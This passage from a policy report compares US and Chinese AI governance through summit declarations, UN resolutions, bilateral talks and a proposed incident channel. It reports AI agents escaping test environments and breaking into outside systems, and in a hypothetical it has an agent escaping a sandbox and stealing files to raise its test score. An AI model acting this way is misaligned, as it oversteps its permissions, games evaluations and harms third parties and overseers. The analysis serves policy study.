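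Democracies do control content, but the rules compared here mostly do not protect regime stability. The strongest case for comparing them to rules that do is the unpublished American framework, because outsiders cannot check its conditions for approval and companies that depend on officials' goodwill have reason not to complain about them. However, no report on the framework describes a political test, and the known decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models concerned cyber abilities and access. If American courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review in which the government must justify a refusal. A voluntary scheme could avoid all of these requirements, even if companies dare not refuse to take part.

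Tech Policy Press argues that China could easily adapt its system for controlling content to restrict models on safety grounds. China can already stop a public launch, so it would mainly need to add tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control.

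## Summit declarations, UN resolutions and the bodies China leads

The American and Chinese governments have very different rules on AI, but they have signed or supported several of the same statements about AI safety. This was possible mostly because the drafters left "safety" undefined and let each country apply the text under its own laws. Some recent statements name specific dangers and contain stronger demands, and neither government has signed those. China has also drafted its own texts and founded an international organisation, and these put much more emphasis on a government's right to run its own affairs.

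The table lists the main joint texts, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | What it means by "safe" | Dangers it stresses | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | A list of qualities, including respect for human rights | Harm to human rights, bias, disinformation | Led | Supported |
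| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | No definition | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | No definition | Unequal access to AI | Supported | Led |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | One adjective among several | Market concentration, threats to the integrity of information | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No definition | Few, and in general terms | Signed | Signed |
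| Paris Call, November 2026 | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Misuse, misalignment, loss of control | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the EU supported the Bletchley Declaration, as James and Suleiman reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* describes safe AI as human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, without defining these terms. It is more definite about the most powerful models, saying that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test them and to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation.

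Chinese officials could accept all of this without changing anything at home. China's Interim Measures had banned "false and harmful information" from chatbots that August, and the declaration leaves open who decides what is false. The signatories also recognised that approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. Britain could therefore go on testing whether models would help someone with weapons, while China tested whether they would produce subversive content.

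Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They described two kinds of severe risk: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also intended to propose risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards, before the following summit in Paris.

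China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign. A smaller group of leaders issued a separate declaration, and its mention of democratic values may have deterred Chinese officials. The ministers' list of dangers is a less likely reason, because TC260 had listed much the same dangers three months earlier.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* finds nothing concrete about AI risks in the summit's statement, and no mention of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people who wanted to present work on security threats and company safety plans had to do so in hotels around the city.

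The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 signatories, including China, France and India, backed the summit agreement. Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and wanted it to address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

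The declaration's content may also have played some part in the US refusal to sign. The signatories agreed to "address the risks that AI could pose to the integrity of information", as quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Vance didn't single out this clause, but he told the summit that governments should not use the label of misinformation to keep opinions from adults. "Integrity of information" is broad enough that a French official could agree to it thinking of Russian bots, and a Chinese official thinking of foreign newspapers. The Trump administration associated the phrase with censorship, whichever government used it.

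The United States again endorsed a summit declaration a year later in New Delhi, where the more than 80 endorsing countries also included China and Britain. The declaration was mostly about the benefits of AI and access to it. It relied on voluntary measures and committed governments to little. The United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said during the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

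*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the Paris and New Delhi summits and the renaming of the British and American institutes as a Western retreat from AI safety. This was a fair reading when the study came out in July, but two months later a number of Western leaders were asking for mandatory tests.

### The narrower texts of autumn 2026

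In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They were responding to AI systems that had got around test safeguards and broken into real systems. They also suggested that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call doesn't mention disinformation or any other kind of content.

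Its signatories include Kazakhstan, which co-sponsored the 2015 code of conduct for information security and was a founding member of China's new AI organisation. Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which all restrict political speech, also signed. A government with a broad idea of security can evidently accept a narrow text about loss of control over AI, as long as it doesn't limit the government's power to restrict speech.

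Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) puts "particular focus" on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on misalignment and loss of control. Again there is nothing about political content. The main promises are:

- Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.
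- Developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents", and look into whether they need a new mechanism for this.

The promise on internal use goes further than China's content standard, which covers only public services. But another promise in the Paris Call is more open to interpretation. It requires "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If China joined, that authority could be the CAC, and a company might then claim to have kept the promise by passing the test for 31 kinds of forbidden content. It would be harder to use that test to satisfy the promises on shutdown and control incidents.

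*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that neither the United States nor China is on the list, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks force, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

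The published versions differ by one word. In Canada's, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to this list. The addition may just be a late correction, and none of the versions explains who would verify what.

### Two UN resolutions

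In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. It defines such AI as reliable, explainable, inclusive and respectful of human rights, among other qualities. It also calls on governments to avoid AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law. An American diplomat could quote this against Chinese surveillance or censorship, yet China co-sponsored the resolution.

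That July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their ability to use AI. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase a Chinese diplomat could quote against American restrictions on selling chips to China. The United States supported the resolution but kept those restrictions in place.

Each government therefore accepted a sentence that its rival could use against it. This carried little risk, because the General Assembly can't compel anyone to follow such a resolution. Both resolutions also exclude military uses of AI, where the two governments would have had more to lose.

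### Sovereignty in China's own texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Much of it, including calls for human control and for tests that match the level of risk, would have fitted into the Bletchley Declaration. Other clauses come closer to the old idea of information security. Under the initiative, companies that supply AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. China also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation or intervening in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order.

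The demand to obey local law is fairly ordinary, since the EU expects the same of American and Chinese companies. The clause on manipulation is more of a problem because the Chinese initiative, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, doesn't define the term. A foreign chatbot that accurately described the Tiananmen killings to a user in Beijing could count as interference in China's "social system", much as an exile's blog could under the 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

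Later Chinese texts focus more on development. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good". The plan lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, but gives more space to infrastructure, open-source models, standards and training. It also proposes testing systems and the sharing of information about threats. Even the Shanghai Cooperation Organization has been cautious about AI. The measures quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* concern infrastructure, talent and investment, in several cases "on a voluntary basis".

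The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in July 2025 that centres on digital sovereignty and the right to development. According to Yao, the leaders also rejected fragmented and duplicate systems of governance and wanted the UN to have the central role.

"Sovereignty", like "safety", has several meanings in these texts. Yao notes that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised big technology companies for monopolising AI. A Brazilian official who signs a statement on digital sovereignty may want data centres at home and less dependence on Californian companies. A Chinese official who signs it may also want the right to decide what chatbots tell people about the Communist Party. The wording doesn't commit Brazil to any position on that kind of control, but it doesn't help anyone object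 to it either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China turned this approach into an institution in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization is based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders.

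The organisation had 38 founding members by November, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), and China was the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations, but its parties don't seem to have promised much about the safety of their models. According to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, it covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The organisation will first help poorer countries develop their ability to use AI, then match suppliers with users, and support the UN's role in governance. Members keep their sovereign equality, and joining places no "unnecessary" constraints on how they develop AI.

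This last assurance is probably part of the organisation's appeal. It promises training, technology and a say in decisions, and asks for little in return. Western summits have offered less of this, and many governments see the risks of the most advanced models as a problem for two or three rich countries. Yao cites Malaysia, where a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models.

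Vietnam's AI law combines ideas from several places. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, an approach similar to the EU's, and requires that people remain able to control them. It also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. Vietnam is a one-party communist state, so that ban can protect the ruling party as well as the public. The law does not include banks of political test questions like China's.

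Vietnam joined the new organisation on 31 July 2026, together with Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Vietnam wrote its security clause before the organisation existed, so China didn't use membership to export it. Joining gave Vietnam access to a group whose members are unlikely to criticise the clause. The Paris Call's text wouldn't have required Vietnam to drop the clause either, but the Call offers much less help with chips and training.

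António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, which is also China's main argument for the organisation.

### The UN's panel, dialogue and deadline

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created two bodies that China and the United States could both take part in: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on civilian AI, and their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings together governments and other groups and ends with a summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text.

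These limits did not satisfy the Trump administration, which saw the panel as UN overreach. The dispute was not about political content or the meaning of safety, since the panel couldn't impose any definition. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Yao reports that participants discussed the panel's preliminary findings at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

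On 23 November Guterres made a more ambitious request, urging governments at a summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the suggested starting point was agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

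The next day Guterres told the Security Council that this would mean common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his warning that AI-driven falsehoods threaten peace because "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace." He was worried about polarisation and mistrust, and didn't ask for rulers to be protected from criticism. Still, a framework that covered falsehoods as well as advanced systems would bring back the argument over what counts as harmful information. Negotiators with only a year might do better to leave falsehoods to another forum.

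### Does vague wording help?

Diplomats sometimes use words that each side can read in its own way, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. Its defenders would argue that only this practice could have brought China and the United States together at Bletchley, and that a weak text keeps officials talking until they can agree on a stronger one. Critics reply that the weak text ends up replacing the stronger one.

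One way to judge this is to ask whether an outsider could tell that a signatory had broken its word.

| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: cooperate on risks, as national circumstances allow | No | More summits, with less attention to risk until 2026 |
| Seoul: develop proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Yes, by looking for them | None in the Paris statement |
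| UN resolution of 2025: set up a panel and a dialogue | Yes | Panel appointed, first dialogue held |
| World AI Cooperation Organization: ratify the founding agreement | Yes | China ratified first |
| Paris Call: publish non-sensitive test results | Partly, as signatories decide what is sensitive | No deadline |
| Paris Call: be able to shut down models, even in training | Only with access to the company | No deadline |

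Governments have mostly kept their promises to set up panels, meetings and organisations. Such promises are easy to check and don't depend on what anyone means by safety. No text that both the United States and China signed or supported contains a duty about AI models themselves that an outsider could check. The ministers at Seoul came closer, without China, but only stated an intention, and the governments at the Paris summit dropped the subject.

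The *International AI Safety Report* gives negotiators a shared account of the evidence, including on loss of control. Defenders of the vague definition of safety can still cite the report in its favor, but the report exists because governments at Bletchley specifically decided to commission it. The vague definition helped only by getting the right governments to attend.

Vague wording also seems less necessary for winning signatures than its defenders think. The September call and the 2015 UN cyber norms were both fairly specific, and governments with a broad idea of security accepted them. Governments would find it much harder to agree on precise wording about content. Even *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in which more than 300 prominent people ask for international prohibitions, lists widespread disinformation and large-scale manipulation among its dangers, the categories that governments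 interpret most differently.

The bigger obstacle to a precise text may be what the countries with the strongest AI companies would have to give up. Mandatory tests by outsiders would expose what American and Chinese models can do, and thresholds might one day stop a company from releasing its best model. Most of the governments that signed the September call have no such company to restrain. A promise to test advanced models for loss of control would mean far more if the United States and China signed it, but so far they have preferred to discuss the subject with each other.

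## The US–China government talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and the next round more than two years later. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on one clear principle, about nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to set up an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but neither had published a definition of an incident.

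They have often described the same meeting differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed AI safety, and raised China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | The same |
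| New York, September 2026 | Agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line | Constructive exchanges on AI during trade talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |

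### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the talks when they met in California in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the two governments were already describing them differently. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety", while the Chinese statement only listed AI alongside other subjects for cooperation, such as counter-narcotics.

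The Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 produced no joint statement. The American delegation said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China's foreign ministry led its team, supported by the CAC and the science, planning and industry ministries. Beijing apparently saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as talks on climate change had once done. A polite meeting can serve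 that aim without reducing any particular risk.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments reported this in nearly the same words and added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

This principle was easier to agree on than "AI safety" because both governments mean the same thing by "nuclear weapon", and the promise does not affect what chatbots may say about the Communist Party. It also required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make the decision. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance. It also leaves a large gap, because an AI system could still analyse the radar data and recommend a launch to the person who decides.

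### The long gap and the Beijing summit

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while the number of incidents grew. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, which kept up unofficial talks with American experts during that time.

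Much of the gap probably had little to do with AI. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and in the spring of 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other to more than 100%.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard points out that this confirmed an earlier announcement by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. But progress was slow, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that the ministry had not commented publicly on the subject since.

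Responsibility for AI had moved mainly to the two countries' trade negotiators, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters and expected the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The change had a practical advantage, because the trade teams met often and had a working relationship. But it also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and farm goods, where either side could use it as a bargaining chip.

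### New York and Washington

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade talks, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent thought the next step was to work out protocols so that both sides could agree on the main risks. The Hong Kong Economic Journal quotes his examples, runaway agents and "non-state actors", including those in cyberspace.

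Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was less specific and described the exchanges during the trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Chinese state radio (2026) called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed. The two lists' passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical.

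| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

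The most visible difference, the word used for AI, matters least. Trump uses "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text of the agreement, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), keeps the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The difference would matter more if officials took "superintelligence" in the sense researchers normally use, a future AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, because they might then never find an incident to report.

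Neither passage contains the words "safety", "security" or *anquan*. The UN's cyber experts had also avoided a disputed term, but they replaced it with a list of fairly specific acts. The American and Chinese drafters chose "risks" and "incidents", which are just as open to interpretation. A Chinese official could count a wave of political rumours as an AI incident, an American official could exclude it, and both would be following the text.

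Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans made a narrower proposal before the summit, an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. This would exclude most ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. But it would not settle whether political content counts, because Chinese law treats protecting the regime as part of national security.

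American officials also set limits on the talks. Kratsios again objected to global governance, writing that dialogue must not "drift" towards it. Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing America's lead.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller account of what Washington wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models and have a direct channel for serious incidents. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents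 involving its own models. The governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

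In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the *anquan* risks of AI and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or another round of talks. It reports that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi continued to speak of "artificial intelligence".

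Bessent may have been describing a private conversation that China preferred not to publicise, or he may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remark about human control. The evidence for this agreement is weaker than the evidence for the Lima agreement, which both governments announced.

The reported principle is also much vaguer than the nuclear one. Armies use AI to sort satellite pictures, plan deliveries and choose targets, and someone who approves a hundred targets in an hour is still "involved" in each decision. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the principle would work. The two armed forces have a more practical project, a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. They agreed in September to sign it soon, but the Chinese announcement did not connect it with AI.

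It is unclear whether the round of AI talks promised for November took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to discuss AI risks and the incident channel in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met there, a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met privately around the summit, or the round may have been postponed. Neither government seems to have announced results by early December.

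Trump and Xi's next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent expects them to meet there for the fourth time in a year. The G20 is unlikely to adopt rules on AI because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern the technology.

### Which incidents would the governments report?

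If the channel were working and each government had promised to report serious AI incidents, each would still have to decide which incidents were serious. Neither has published criteria, so how each would probably interpret the term has to be inferred from its officials' statements and its other policies. For the United States, the best guides are the proposal about national security threats and Bessent's examples. For China, they are TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and what officials and state media have said about AI risks.

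**An agent breaks out of a test.** An American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in a closed environment. The agent escapes, breaks into another company's servers, some of which are in China, and copies files that help it score better on the test. The case resembles the breakouts of summer 2026.

Both governments would probably count a serious breakout as an incident. Bessent's first example was runaway agents, and TC260's framework lists escapes from test environments under loss of control. It is less certain that they would count a minor breakout. When asked about one of the summer's cases, Bessent blamed the AI company's managers and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. An official who sees a breakout mainly as a company's fault might leave it to the police and the courts.

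A report would be most useful to the Chinese victims, who would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for spying or the start of an attack. The report could tell them that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and so help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that worries Bessent. But a spy agency could make the same claim, so Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, and those would reveal how well an unreleased American model can hack.

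**A fake video of a leader sets off unrest.** The video shows a Chinese leader announcing that banks will freeze people's savings. Crowds gather outside the banks, and investigators find that someone made the video with an American company's model.

Chinese officials would very likely call this an AI incident. Chen Yixin's essay treats deepfakes as a threat to political security. The state news site China Economic Net (2026) welcomed the new channel with a commentary that lists the spread of false information first among AI's risks, ahead of privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious misuse. Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of five essays written with the new talks in view, includes one on how the two countries might cooperate against AI disinformation. None of these texts defines an incident for the channel, but they all suggest that China would want the definition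 to include false content.

American officials would probably disagree, because nobody has lost control of the model or broken into a computer, and the Trump administration regards government action against misinformation as a pretext for censorship. They would also worry about what China might ask for next. If the video's creator were a Chinese dissident in California, a report could lead to a demand for that person's name. The channel would then serve the same purpose as the 2011 code of conduct's promise to help curb information that threatens other countries' stability.

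A fake video of Trump ordering an attack on Chinese ships could start a war between the two countries. Both governments would want to expose it within minutes, whatever they thought about disinformation in general.

A definition based on that danger has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule for AI would cover the video of the attack order but not the one about the banks. It would also exclude most breakouts, so it would be too narrow on its own.

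A criminal gang in a third country downloads an open Chinese model, removes its protections and uses it in a cyberattack that shuts down a group of American hospitals.

The American reading easily covers this, because Bessent named non-state actors in cyberspace. The Chinese reading probably does too, because TC260's framework criticises open models for this weakness.

But the Chinese government might not be able to give a warning, because a developer can't see what people do with copies of its model on their own computers. The Americans would probably find out first. China would also have a reason to play down the model's role and call the attack ordinary cybercrime. Quartz reported in July that the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models, and a confirmed attack on hospitals would strengthen the case for those limits. If the gang had used an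 American model against Chinese hospitals, the US government would have a similar reason to say little.

| Incident | American reading | Chinese reading | What could still prevent a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into outside systems | Yes, if serious | Yes, if serious | The details show what the model can do |
| Fake video causes unrest in China | Probably not | Yes | The governments disagree about political speech |
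| Fake video of an order to attack | Yes | Probably | Officials may not have time |
| Open model used against hospitals | Yes | Probably | The developer may not know; an admission may bring restrictions |

The two readings clearly conflict over only one of these cases. Negotiators could leave that one out and begin with the others, but they would still have to overcome each government's reasons for keeping quiet.

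### Why the results are thin

China's most consistent complaint is about export controls. Its delegation raised American restrictions in Geneva, and a China Daily editorial (2026) published a week before the Shenzhen meeting accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while limiting exports of advanced technology to China. A Chinese official may reasonably ask why China should help make American AI safer while the United States is trying to keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. However, the two governments agreed on the nuclear statement and the incident channel while these controls were in place. The controls probably make China less willing to share information, but they do not rule out agreements.

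The talks have not produced any limits on AI models, and rivalry explains this better than disagreement over the meaning of "safety" does. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, not because of how he understood the word. According to Quartz, Chinese authorities have been discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most capable models. Both governments hope to gain an advantage from AI, so they will find it easier to promise talks than to promise tests that might delay a release.

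Mistrust makes even small promises harder to carry out. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese groups in a White House memo of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". It also reports that the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that the department said had helped Iran attack American forces. After accusations like these, each side may suspect that a question about an incident is really an attempt to gather intelligence.

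An AI channel could also fail in a crisis because one side doesn't answer, however carefully officials had defined its terms. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two armed forces already had a telephone line and knew what the incident was.

The disagreement over what safety means has probably done less damage so far. None of these accounts cites it as a cause of the two-year gap or the lack of results. The terms of the nuclear statement were clear, yet more than a year passed without official talks to build on it. In September 2026 the drafters left out the disputed word, but the agreement still had little substance.

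Trust between the two governments would reduce the danger more than a shared definition of AI safety. Even if both adopted the same definition and limited it to loss of control and cyberattacks, American companies would still want to hide what their unreleased models can do, and China would still object to the chip controls. If the governments trusted each other, they could start exchanging warnings about runaway agents while keeping their different definitions and continuing to argue about fake videos.

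The definitions will matter more if officials start writing a list of incidents to report. Chinese negotiators might then insist on including false political content, and American negotiators would have good reason to refuse. The dispute could delay the channel or leave it with a definition so vague that each government decides for itself what to report. Bessent's idea of agreeing on the main risks first is therefore sensible, provided the two sides can start with the risks they both already recognise.

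## Unofficial dialogues between American, Chinese and other experts

American and Chinese experts kept meeting during the two years without official talks. In these Track II dialogues, they have signed joint warnings about AI and compared what each side means by terms such as "loss of control". Some participants believe the dialogues also helped lead to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The experts have rarely discussed political content, which has made agreement easier.

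### How the talks work

In a Track II dialogue, participants can try out an idea without committing a government to it, then tell officials at home what the other side might accept. One of the oldest series on AI pairs Brookings with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). At Brookings' online event *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced the series to a conversation at a Beijing conference in July 2019 with a former vice foreign minister who then chaired the centre. The teams first met that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

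Many of the participants know their governments well. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. Other participants have included a designer of war games, a Chinese professor of military law and Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks and later ran an association of AI companies. Meserole feared an arms race in which each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so. He also thought new rules might spread from the two leading powers to everyone else, as some nuclear rules had.

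The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Minderoo is the charity of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Private money makes the talks less dependent on either government, but donors and participants have a reason to overstate the results.

CISS also holds talks with Europeans through the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions a series of dialogues between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and counts Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with Xi Jinping about AI as Track II diplomacy.

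### Five statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded them. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Each meeting has ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register the most capable models, audit their developers and spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
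| Beijing, March 2024 | Keep AI systems from crossing five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treat AI safety as a "global public good" and prepare together for emergencies |
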